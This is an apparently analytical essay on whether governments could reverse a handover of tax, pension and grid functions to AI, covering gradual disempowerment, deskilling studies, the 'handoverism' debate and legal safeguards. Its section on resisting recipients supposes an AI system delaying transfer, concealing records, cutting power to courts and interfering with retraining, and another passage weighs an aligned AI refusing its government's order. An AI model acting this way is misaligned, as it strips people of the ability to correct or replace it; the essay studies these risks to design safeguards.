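If an AI system has taken over tax collection, the taxes keep coming in and there is no emergency. A reopened tax office would have to compete with a service that already works, and its new staff would be slower and make more mistakes. The country would pay for both for several years. A minister who proposed this would have to justify the extra spending and the worse service to voters.

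When AI has replaced an institution, the country has time to rebuild it, because it can train people while the system goes on paying pensions. If the institution has simply gone, the country has to rebuild it while people go without the service. Rebuilding is therefore safer after replacement, but it is harder to find the will to do it.

People also find it harder to see that anything needs rebuilding. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, uses "capacity dissolution" for cases where an institution's outputs survive but people lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair them. The early signs often look like improvement. For example, a public agency classifies applications faster and applicants can still appeal, but the caseworker can no longer explain why someone was refused. People tend to notice the loss only when they have to fix the system or do without it.

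Yao adds that refusing an automated service means little if people cannot do anything after they refuse. The same is true of rescission, because a country that can end the contract only by blacking out its cities will probably never use its right to do so.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control in this way without any AI system seizing power. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will.

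People keep institutions responsive to human interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly by being necessary to them. Pay for human labour has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for more than a century, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate the influence that comes from being needed because they have never been without it.

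If AI does more of the work, people lose influence. A strike has little effect on an employer who no longer needs the strikers. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may also pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

The damage then spreads from one system to another. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers can spend their wealth on influencing the law, and favourable laws make them richer. Eventually people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be permanent.

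"Gradual Disempowerment" is most relevant to a handover in its account of the state. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, which limits what any ruler can do, but an automated force might not refuse. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could become too complex for people to use without AI help.

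Attempts to protect people can also backfire. If workers lose their jobs and the state supports them from AI profits, they depend on the state more than before, while it depends on them less.

According to the argument, people stop training for a job when they expect AI to take it, which can be well before AI can do it. This reduces the human capacity to resume control. In the invented example, a student in year 1 would have little reason to spend four years learning to run a power grid, so the supply of new engineers would run out before the last of the old ones retired.

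This is an argument about incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues list measuring disempowerment as future research. The last step is the weakest, because they give good reasons to expect people's influence to shrink, but it could still stabilise or recover. They doubt that it would, mainly because a country or company that kept people in charge would fall behind competitors that did not.

### Would people put up with it?

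Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that they probably would not, at least not quietly. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has argued that many smaller harms from AI could accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both accounts treat technology as the driving force and people as onlookers. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

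He notes that all the feedback in these accounts makes matters worse. Job losses give AI companies more power, which leads to more job losses, but the losses never make voters angry enough to stop the process. He describes several ways events could go differently.

People act on what they believe about a technology, whatever its real effects. A healthy bank can fail because its customers think it is failing. Similarly, a belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could change politics before AI has taken many jobs.

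Workers have also organised in response to new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the workers now at risk from AI may organise better than earlier ones, since many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects them to face opposition from an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on the technology.

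A single political decision can fix the course of a technology for generations. In 1846, Parliament passed a law that ended a dispute over the width of British railway tracks. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. Early decisions about AI could have equally lasting effects. Those decisions will vary from place to place because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions and rules. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform.

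His last mechanism is psychological. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and carers and will defend them. Others will feel that AI is restricting their freedom and will push back, as people often do when they think they are losing a choice.

People's expectations of advanced AI could cause a sudden change in society large enough to redirect the technology itself. Jedlička calls such a change a "social singularity". A prediction of disempowerment could then prove false because it alarmed people into preventing that outcome.

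He concedes, however, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before anything interrupted it. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may just have been lucky, and he accepts that control "could still be lost permanently".

He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about politics, though they do discuss protest and argue that AI-run security forces could predict and suppress it. But most of his mechanisms affect whether a handover happens, and fewer affect whether a country can reverse one. The machine-breakers, for example, did not get rid of the machines. Angry voters in year 6 could elect a government determined to rescind the handover, but they could not supply the engineers needed to run the grid.

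Some of his mechanisms would even make reversal harder, particularly the loyalist bloc and people's attachment to the systems they use. The differences between countries are the most hopeful part of his case, because they make it more likely that some country will still have trained officials to lend.

### Is there a point of no return?

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which a society cannot rebuild lost human capacity through its normal institutions. Rebuilding would still be physically possible, but it would cost so much for so long, while AI systems already did the work well, that no institution would rationally pay for it.

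In Sahoo's model, a society's capacity to challenge and change AI decisions falls each year by 8 per cent multiplied by the share of decisions it has delegated, and by a further 9 per cent if the capacity goes unused. If people delegate every decision and never use this capacity, it would fall by 17 per cent a year, leaving about 6 per cent of the original after fifteen years and about 2 per cent after twenty.

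| Assumed decay | Yearly loss from delegation | Yearly loss from disuse | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3% | 2% | 40–50 years |
| Baseline | 8% | 9% | 15–20 years |
| Fast | 15% | 15% | 8–12 years |

These dates follow from the assumed rates. Sahoo takes the rates from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and forgetting, and admits that they are very uncertain. More seriously, the equation has no term for training anyone, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise, whatever a government does. The equation therefore cannot test whether recovery is possible. Sahoo reports that a full set of institutional reforms would let capacity recover, but the equation as printed cannot produce that result.

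The historical evidence is also thin. Sahoo calculates that American federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and did not recover after the financial crisis. Sahoo puts the 2007 figure at about 86 per cent of all federal spending. That cannot be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year. In any case, a smaller budget does not show that the government lost the ability to plan.

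Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter test. They define humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic means of restoring it. Delegation, dependence and even a long interruption of control are not enough. Failure to recover by some date does not prove permanence either, so anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains.

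The invented country clearly has not reached that point in year 6, because it still has a parliament, a court and 2,000 people who know the work. It might not have done so by year 40 either.

This is a sensible rule for using the word "permanent", but much depends on what counts as realistic. Sahoo would presumably say that a recovery no government would ever fund is not realistic. Sienicki and Sienicki could reply that governments sometimes fund very expensive projects, especially after a shock. A system that isn't permanent by this test could also still last for someone's whole life, even if their grandchildren might one day replace it.

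### What happens to people's skills

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI tool was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

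The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The Hospitalist reported that detection dropped at all four centres, though by very different amounts. But the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. It cautions that a before-and-after comparison over a few months in one country could reflect the season, a different mix of patients or some other trend.

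Others dispute what the fall means. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call it "skill reallocation", because people practise part of a job less when a tool reliably does it, and attend to other things. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. In a letter printed beside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who might never learn to search the bowel systematically. Budzyń and two co-authors answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the question needs proper trials.

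A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
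|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Six doctors found fewer polyps than before, five found more and two found about the same number. The trial could have missed a small effect, since some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

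The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone.

If so, a few months of practice might restore much of what the 2,000 remaining officials had forgotten. But the doctors in both studies kept examining patients throughout, so neither study shows what happens to people who stop doing a job entirely for five years. The invented country's larger problem is that 48,000 officials have left, and practice by those who stayed will not bring them back.

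### How long rebuilding would take

Suppose each official can train three more people in three years, and everyone who finishes becomes a trainer too. The number of officials then quadruples every three years, so a country that starts with *N* officials has *N* × 4^(*t*/3) after *t* years.

| Officials at the start | Growth needed | Time to reach 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 11,600 | 4.3 times | About 3 years |
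| 2,000 | 25 times | About 7 years |
| 200 | 250 times | About 12 years |
| 20 | 2,500 times | About 17 years |
| None | No multiple is enough | Never |

Losing nine-tenths of the remaining staff, such as going from 200 officials to 20, adds only about five years. Losing the last 20 matters far more, so even a small group is worth keeping.

Starting two years late delays full staffing by nearly six years. The country had 11,600 officials at the end of year 4, when it already knew about the lie. If it had persuaded them all to stay and begun training then, it would have had a full staff soon after year 7. If it begins in year 6 with 2,000 officials, it has to wait until about year 13.

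The calculation assumes that nobody leaves. If a tenth of the staff left every year, 2,000 officials would need about nine years to reach 50,000. If more than about 37 per cent left every year, the country would lose people faster than it could train them and would never reach 50,000. This is a kind of reversibility threshold, and it depends on how fast people leave compared with how fast they learn, rather than on how many officials remain. A country with 200 committed officials might therefore be able to rebuild when one with 20,000 demoralised officials could not.

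The model leaves out a lot that would slow the country down. Officials who are teaching cannot also run the tax system. A benefits clerk cannot train a grid engineer, so the pace would depend on the scarcest specialists. By the later rounds, most of the trainers would be recent trainees. If training ran in fixed three-year classes, the country would have 32,000 officials after six years and would have to wait until year nine for the rest.

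The model also omits factors that would speed up rebuilding. Some of those 48,000 people are still alive and might come back for good pay. The country could hire foreigners. It might also need fewer than 50,000 officials if ordinary software did more of the routine work. "Never" is too strong for the bottom row, because the first tax collectors had no one to train them either. A country that started with nobody would have to learn the job from books, records and mistakes, and the model can't estimate how long that would take.

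The most important omission is probably AI help with training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had used AI during their initial training performed better when they later worked independently. The study was retrospective and covered six doctors, so it is only weak evidence. But a good AI tutor could teach thousands of people at once without being taken away from operational work. If it cut each round of training from three years to one, the number of officials would grow from 2,000 to 50,000 in a little over two years.

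With such a tutor, a country might not need any remaining staff of its own. But it would need to be sure that the lessons were correct and complete, and the system with the most information about the invented country's grid belongs to the company that lied.

### Three kinds of recipient

How far the country can rely on that help depends on the recipient. A cooperative recipient would open its records, teach the new officials and keep services running until they were ready. The country would still need a government able to make decisions and people willing to learn, but it would hardly need a court or any means of enforcement. The country should have outsiders test the trainees on problems the recipient did not set, because people who learn a job only from the recipient may not know what it left out.

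A passive recipient stops when told to but does nothing else to help. It does not teach, and its records are in a form that only it can use. Switching it off would immediately leave nothing in place of the institution it replaced. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that when essential services depend on the system, a shutdown can create a greater hazard than the one it removes. A shutdown may also fail to stop everything if other systems and people are already acting on the system's output.

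The country would do better to leave a passive system on while it trained people by other means. Its officials could study years of tax assessments and grid decisions and try to reproduce them. This would be slow and might take more than seven years, but nobody would be working against them.

A recipient that resists is much harder to deal with, and it matters whether the resistance comes from the company or from the AI system. A company might appeal every ruling, lobby parliament and threaten to withdraw its engineers, but governments know how to handle this. If the AI system still obeyed lawful orders, a court could remove the directors and put an administrator in charge.

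If the AI system resisted, a court order would have no obvious effect on it. The system could delay the transfer, conceal records or cut power to the courthouse. Officers could disconnect it by force, but that would also end the services it provides, so the country would first have to train people to run them. The training would take about seven years, and the system would be able to watch it and have reason to interfere.

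The system might also have human allies. Jedlička's loyalists could include the pensioners, who would reasonably fear for their payments. If the country had also automated its police, it would have lost the officers who might have carried out the court's order, which is one of the dangers Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Power that comes back on request

Some people find much of this unnecessary. They argue that if an AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want, it will return power when they ask for it. The country does not need bailiffs or a reserve staff, because it can tell the system to train people and to leave when they are ready.

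This argument is strong if the system really is aligned. Depending on such a system would be far better than depending on a company that lies, and the country would very likely get its power back. But the country would have to be right about the alignment, and after the handover it would have few independent ways to check.

Republican political philosophers (named after the Roman republic, not the American party) have a deeper objection, which applies even if the country is right. Philip Pettit, who did much to revive this tradition, holds that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their life, even if that power is never used. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he depends on the master's continued goodwill. In the same way, a people that governs itself only because an AI system is willing to let it does not really govern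 itself.

The republican idea of domination is broader than the one in Bales's work on AI takeover. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, Bales uses the word for AI systems that actively exercise power over people. On the republican view, an AI system could dominate a country that had no means of overruling it, even if the system never gave an order.

Every government depends on others' willingness to obey it. Parliament relies on soldiers, clerks and judges, and defenders of aligned AI can point out that a well-designed AI system might be more dependable than they are. But parliament depends on a great many people, who can watch one another and whom it can replace one at a time. Someone who wanted to overthrow it would need help from thousands of them, any of whom could refuse. If a single system does all the work, the country has nobody to turn to when that system refuses.

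So the republican objection is strongest against a handover that has destroyed the capacity to resume control. A country would not be relying on the system's goodwill if it kept courts and police that could function without the system, and enough engineers to run the grid themselves. It could use AI as heavily as it liked and still govern itself, much as Yao thinks citizens can delegate lawmaking to representatives as long as they can still understand, criticise and replace them.

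The invented country has lost that capacity, and even a perfectly aligned system would face an awkward choice in year 6. If it obeyed the order to hand over the grid at once, 2,000 officials could not run it and people might die in the blackouts. If it refused until enough people had trained, it would serve the country's interest but disobey its elected government. Most people would probably prefer the refusal. But the system would then decide when the country was ready to govern itself, and the government could not overrule it if it decided wrongly.

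## Do the handovers now proposed leave a way back, and what would secure one?

The company in the invented example lied to get its contract, but in the autumn of 2026 AI developers and their critics began arguing about whether humanity should knowingly put AI systems in charge. They call the view that it should, or inevitably will, "handoverism". No legislature has adopted any of the proposals, so there is nothing yet to rescind, but the proposals differ a good deal in who could take the power back.

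### Five versions of a handover

The essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea that October in "Against Against Handover". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises his main distinction, which is between successionists and handoverists. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Handoverists want people to keep putting their own interests first, but think that aligned AI systems in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander rejects successionism and finds handoverism plausible.

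He calls his five versions "Kemalist AI", "President Claude" (after Anthropic's AI model), "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The first four names recall familiar political arrangements. The table shows what each arrangement would mean if its name were taken literally and AI filled the role.

| Version | What the name recalls | Who grants the power | Who could revoke it | What people keep |
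|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | The Turkish army as guardian of Atatürk's secular republic | Whoever writes the constitution | In practice, mainly the guardian itself | Elections, within limits the guardian enforces |
| President Claude | An elected president | Voters | Voters at the next election, or a legislature that can impeach | A legislature, courts and the next election |
| Parliament of Angels | A legislature of benevolent members | Whoever chooses the members | Voters, if the members face election | The choice of members, if there is one |
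| Night Watchman | A minimal state that only prevents violence, theft and fraud | The people it protects | Perhaps nobody, if it holds all the force | Everything except the use of force |
| God | A benevolent ruler without limits | Whoever gives the AI its instructions | Nobody, unless the AI agrees | Whatever the AI leaves them |

Under the "God" version, once people were convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes this line from Alexander's essay and says she thinks he prefers this version. A benevolent AI might well leave people a way back, but that would be the AI's decision. It is also unclear who would give the instruction. If a company's staff did, a few hundred employees would have given the AI power over everyone else.

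A guardian that decides when to take power also controls when to return it. The Turkish army, for example, removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980. It gave power back to civilians both times, but on its own timetable, and after 1980 under a constitution that kept a formal role for the generals.

Electing an AI president leaves a way back only if another candidate could do the job. If the AI president had replaced the civil service during its first term, no human opponent could run the office.

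### A plan for 2040

Teslo finds the most concrete account of a handover in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

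The deal between the two governments would forbid rapid, automated AI research, open the leading training centres to inspection, and spread advanced AI among several companies and countries. It would also make progress reversible, because if the deal collapsed, a government could destroy the chips its rival had installed since signing, for example with a kill switch.

This would give governments a way back from a broken deal while they were still in charge, but it would be of little use after a handover. Destroying the chips would stop the AI systems, but governments would still need a way to collect taxes. One of the plan's writers has since said that by the end of the scenario people should mostly be handing decisions to AI, because it might be wise enough to solve nearly all the remaining problems. The writer concedes that such AI may be very hard to build.

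So governments would grant the power under Plan A, and what people kept would depend on terms not yet settled. The ten-year delay may matter more for reversibility than the kill switch. Governments could use the time to decide which offices must stay open and to train people for them. They could also delegate more every year, which would leave fewer people able to govern in 2040 than in 2030.

### The objectors

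Someone building AI at a large laboratory told Teslo, a scientist and writer, that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other once superintelligence existed. She replies that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. She estimates, from impression rather than a survey, that 30 to 40 per cent of AI safety researchers outside the companies hold some version of his view.

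Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had heard similar things. In an October lecture, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take over more and more of the running of companies and governments. He said people did not agree that this was good: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball later published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own opinion, not the company's.

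If Ball is right about the mood, the industry's agreement is poor evidence of a choice, as was the invented country's use of a system it could not do without. But the country really did depend on its system, while people who believe nobody can prevent a handover may be wrong.

OpenAI set out its position as a company on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write there that AI should leave people with more power over their lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on those limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

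A limit of this kind would make it more likely that people could still overrule the systems they use, but it would not keep tax inspectors in their jobs. The system in the invented example does not need superhuman intelligence to replace 48,000 officials, so a country could lose its capacity to resume control even if the software stayed well under any limit the companies agreed on.

### Amodei's disavowal

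In late November Axios reported that executives at other companies were attacking a view they thought common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that he or the company supports a handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubts the company had fully approved. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026), who dislikes the whole idea of handover, says that what seems to be the same slide depicted "utopia ruled by God in a box".

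In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks readers could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's own essays, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Parekh mentions one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". But expecting a handoff is different from wanting one, and a colleague's opinion is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks.

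Sincerity would matter a good deal if a company made such a statement to win a contract. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), directors borrowed from the public, saying they would use the money to expand their business, when they meant to pay off pressing debts. The Court of Appeal held that a false statement about one's intentions is a false statement of fact. But a company that honestly meant to leave people in control and later changed its mind would not have misrepresented anything. A government that wants a way back should therefore write it into the contract rather than rely on what the supplier's chief executive believes.

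### The complaint that critics have no plan

Mowshowitz dislikes handover too, but says that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know that people do not want a handover, but the companies have nothing better to offer and fall back on vague talk of democracy. He admires a proposal by the researcher Boaz Barak for keeping people in charge, but notes that it depends on a cap on the speed of progress that Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

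He is right that a declaration in favour of human control is not a plan. His complaint concerns systems that could outwit any institution, and the law of trusts or mergers would not restrain such a system. But governments are already delegating work to much weaker systems, whose suppliers still obey courts. Lawyers have well-tested ways of keeping a transaction reversible, and most could be put in place for these weaker systems before anyone settles the argument about superintelligence.

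### Why some people would want no way back

There is a serious case for making a handover permanent. If an AI system governed better than people do, removing it would make things worse, and ambitious politicians would compete for the power to remove it.

A newsletter essay from the research group Forethought gives a different reason that might support the same conclusion. It argues for handing power to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even if these differ substantially from present practice, because AI might otherwise permanently fix the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century. People in 1750 with a veto over moral change might well have used it to protect slavery, and people today may be wrong about something just as serious.

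However, the fear of making a mistake permanent is also a reason to keep a way back. An AI system could reach a wrong answer, and if nobody could overrule it, that answer would last as long as the system did. A veto that takes years to use and needs broad agreement would slow good changes without making bad ones permanent.

A commitment also rarely needs to be permanent to work. A central bank can keep interest rates high for years against the wishes of ministers, yet in most countries the legislature could repeal the law that lets it. Repeal is slow and public, which is usually enough to make the commitment hold. When constitutions do make something permanent, they tend to protect people's ability to change their rulers, which a permanent handover would remove. Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy.

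The strongest reason against making a handover permanent is that a country that gives up a way back and later needs it may have no remedy, while one that keeps a way back it never needs has only wasted some money.

### Holding things in place until a judge decides

A trial can take years, and by the end one side may have changed the situation so much that winning is worthless to the other. An English court can therefore grant an interim injunction, a temporary order that keeps matters as they are until it decides the case.

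In *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), Cyanamid had a patent on dissolving surgical stitches and wanted to keep Ethicon's rival product off the market until the trial. The House of Lords said that to get a temporary order, a claimant need not show it will probably win, only that there is a serious question to try. The judge then asks whether money could later make up for either side's loss, and which side the order would hurt more. The claimant normally has to promise to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be unjustified.

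Cyanamid got its injunction partly because surgeons and patients might grow used to Ethicon's stitches before the trial. Even if Cyanamid then won, it could hardly take the stitches away without damaging its own reputation. A payment system becomes hard to withdraw in the same way once pensioners are used to it.

In the invented example, a judge could have ordered the company in year 4 to preserve its records, keep the control rooms and take on no new departments. The judge could not have ordered the staff to stay, because English courts do not compel employees to work. The government would have had to persuade them with better pay and useful work. A public equivalent would be a standing rule that, once a credible challenge to a handover begins, nobody may close any more offices or delete any records until a court decides the challenge.

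Competition authorities have the same trouble with mergers, because it is very hard to separate two companies after they have combined their staff and computers. Facebook bought Giphy, a library of animated images, in May 2020. The following month Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Facebook to run Giphy as a separate business while it investigated the merger, and later fined the company £50.5 million for failing to report properly on whether it was doing so. The authority eventually told the company to sell Giphy. Giphy was still a working business, and the company sold it in 2023 for $53 million, a fraction of what it had paid.

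For a tax system, holding separate would mean keeping the old office as a working organisation for the first few years. It would have its own head, budget and records, and it would assess a share of real taxpayers, perhaps one in twenty, chosen at random. This would cost more than dismissing the staff, but it would keep them in practice and let the government see whether the AI system's assessments are any better.

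### Powers the giver can take back

In a trust, the person who sets it up (the settlor) transfers property to a trustee, who must manage it for the beneficiaries as the trust document directs. Under English law, the settlor cannot revoke the trust unless they reserved a power to do so. Many American states have adopted the opposite rule, which lets the settlor take the property back unless the document says otherwise. A legislature could go further than the American rule and make every delegation of public power to an AI system revocable, whatever the contract says.

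A settlor who loses mental capacity can no longer use a power to revoke, so lawyers plan ahead by naming somebody who can act instead. English law is more cautious about powers of attorney, under which one person authorises another to act for them. An ordinary power of attorney ends if the giver loses mental capacity, because the giver can no longer supervise. One meant to continue after that requires extra formalities, including an independent person's certificate that the giver understands it and registration by an official.

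Something similar would suit a handover. An ordinary contract could let an AI system run a service for as long as the government had enough trained people to supervise and replace it. If their number fell below a set level, the system could keep its existing work but take on nothing more, and an independent body would have to report the shortfall to parliament. A government that wanted an arrangement to outlast its ability to supervise the system would have to say so openly and meet a much higher standard of consent.

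A cooling-off period lets a customer cancel a contract without proving wrongdoing. In Britain, someone who buys a service online generally has fourteen days to cancel, but must pay for any work they asked the supplier to do in the meantime. If the trader fails to tell them about this right, the period can last up to a year longer, which gives traders a reason to disclose it.

A fourteen-day cooling-off period would be far too short for handing an electricity grid to AI. A public version might last two years, with the old offices still open. Before it ended, officials would need to try resuming the work, since nobody could otherwise judge whether they were able to.

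### Rehearsals and records

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine by taking over the computers of three distribution companies. The companies sent crews to the substations to switch the power back on by hand, and most customers had electricity again within hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

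A government could rehearse the same thing on purpose. It might run one region's grid without the AI system for a weekend each year, or have officials pay one town's pensions for a month, and publish how long it took and what went wrong. Someone other than the supplier should choose the date and place, because a supplier that knew them in advance could prepare only for the test.

Records need to be tested too. Companies that depend on another firm's software sometimes have a third party hold a copy of the code, to be released if the supplier fails. Customers often discover, when they need the copy, that it is out of date or that nobody can make it work. A national archive that held the grid's records and operating manuals should have outside engineers use them every year, without the company's help.

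Yao argues that a right to refuse depends on having an alternative, and these measures all preserve one. The alternative could sometimes be another AI supplier instead of human staff. Parekh expects billions of AI systems working for different people, rather than one or two that run everything. A country with several suppliers could dismiss one that lied. But switching suppliers would not help if they all had the same flaw, or if the country wanted to make the decisions itself.

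### Powers that lapse

England's Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the king to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament has had to renew the legal basis for military discipline ever since. At first it passed a new Act about once a year, but now it passes one every five years and approves an order in each year between. Because the legal basis lapses unless it is renewed, Parliament can end it without having to find a reason.

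Renewal can easily become routine, though. After bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs in November 1974, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. It kept renewing and replacing those temporary powers for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent law.

A handover that lapses unless parliament renews it can still be hard to end. If the country has no one else to run the grid, voting against renewal means a blackout, and hardly any members of parliament will do it. To let them vote no without causing one, the contract should say what happens if renewal fails. For example, it could require the company to keep running the grid at cost for three more years, taking on no new work, while it trains its replacements.

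### The cost of a reserve

Suppose the 50,000 officials had cost 6 billion a year, a billion more than the company's fee. A reserve of 5,000 would cost 600 million a year at the same rate, leaving the government only 400 million of the billion it had hoped to save. A rival country that kept no reserve would have the whole billion to spend on something else.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" says it is easy to oppose handing power to AI in principle. But he says that for decades the organisations that have bet most heavily on AI have been the most successful, and that they end up giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original purpose.

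The reserve still looks worth buying on most assumptions. It would cost 6 billion over ten years. With a one in twenty chance of needing it in that time, it would pay for itself if being without it then would cost more than 120 billion. A long failure of a country's electricity, tax and pension systems could easily do that much damage. This calculation slightly overstates the reserve's value, because 5,000 people would reduce the damage rather than prevent it.

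A safeguard is also more likely to last if it only costs money than if it slows the AI system down. A country could keep paying officials to be on standby and still compete, because they do not slow the system down. Requiring a person to approve every decision does slow it down, and a government might quickly drop that rule, especially in its armed forces, if it thought a hostile neighbour had done so.

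Countries have dealt with this kind of pressure before by agreeing on a common minimum. A bank that holds more capital than its rivals earns less in good years, so since 1988 the main financial centres have set shared rules on how much capital banks must hold. Governments could similarly agree on minimum reserves of trained staff. Inspectors could count people and watch drills more easily than they could measure what goes on inside an AI system. An agreement would still be hard to reach and tempting to break.

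### Bad rulers could revoke too

Whoever holds the power to take control back from AI might be a tyrant. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could seize a country if its AI workforce were loyal only to the head of government, or secretly loyal to someone else. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier American presidents however much legal power they gained, and that AI removes those constraints.

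On this view, an AI system that nobody can dismiss might protect a country from its own rulers, because a president who can revoke the system's authority can then install an obedient version.

The danger comes mainly from combining the power to stop a system with the power to redirect it, and the law can separate the two. Revocation could return tax collection to a tax office with thousands of staff and its own legal duties, and give the president no new control over the software. It could also require votes in two chambers, a delay of several months and court review. Retaining so many officials is expensive, but a would-be dictator who revoked the handover would have to govern through them, and any of them might refuse.

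These safeguards would not stop a ruler who already controlled the bodies that vote. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to lapse after four years. By then the Reichstag had only Nazi members and their guests, who renewed it in 1937 and 1939. In 1943 Hitler extended it himself. Such safeguards have to be working before the recipient of power is strong enough to capture them. A permanent AI guardian would have the same weakness, since whoever controlled its design at the start would have captured it for good.

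### Rights that make delegation look safe

Sahoo raises the possibility that formal rights to challenge AI decisions lend legitimacy to further delegation. For example, a ministry might close its last staffed office and point out that anyone can appeal. If few people did, ministers might treat the low number of appeals as proof that the public was satisfied, and another ministry might follow. Without the right of appeal, the public might have resisted the first closure.

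Australia has had something close to this with ordinary software. Under its robodebt scheme, the government calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across the year, and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in favour of people who appealed, finding that the method had no legal basis. The department did not contest those rulings in a higher forum, where the decisions would have been public, and it kept using the method on everyone else until late 2019.

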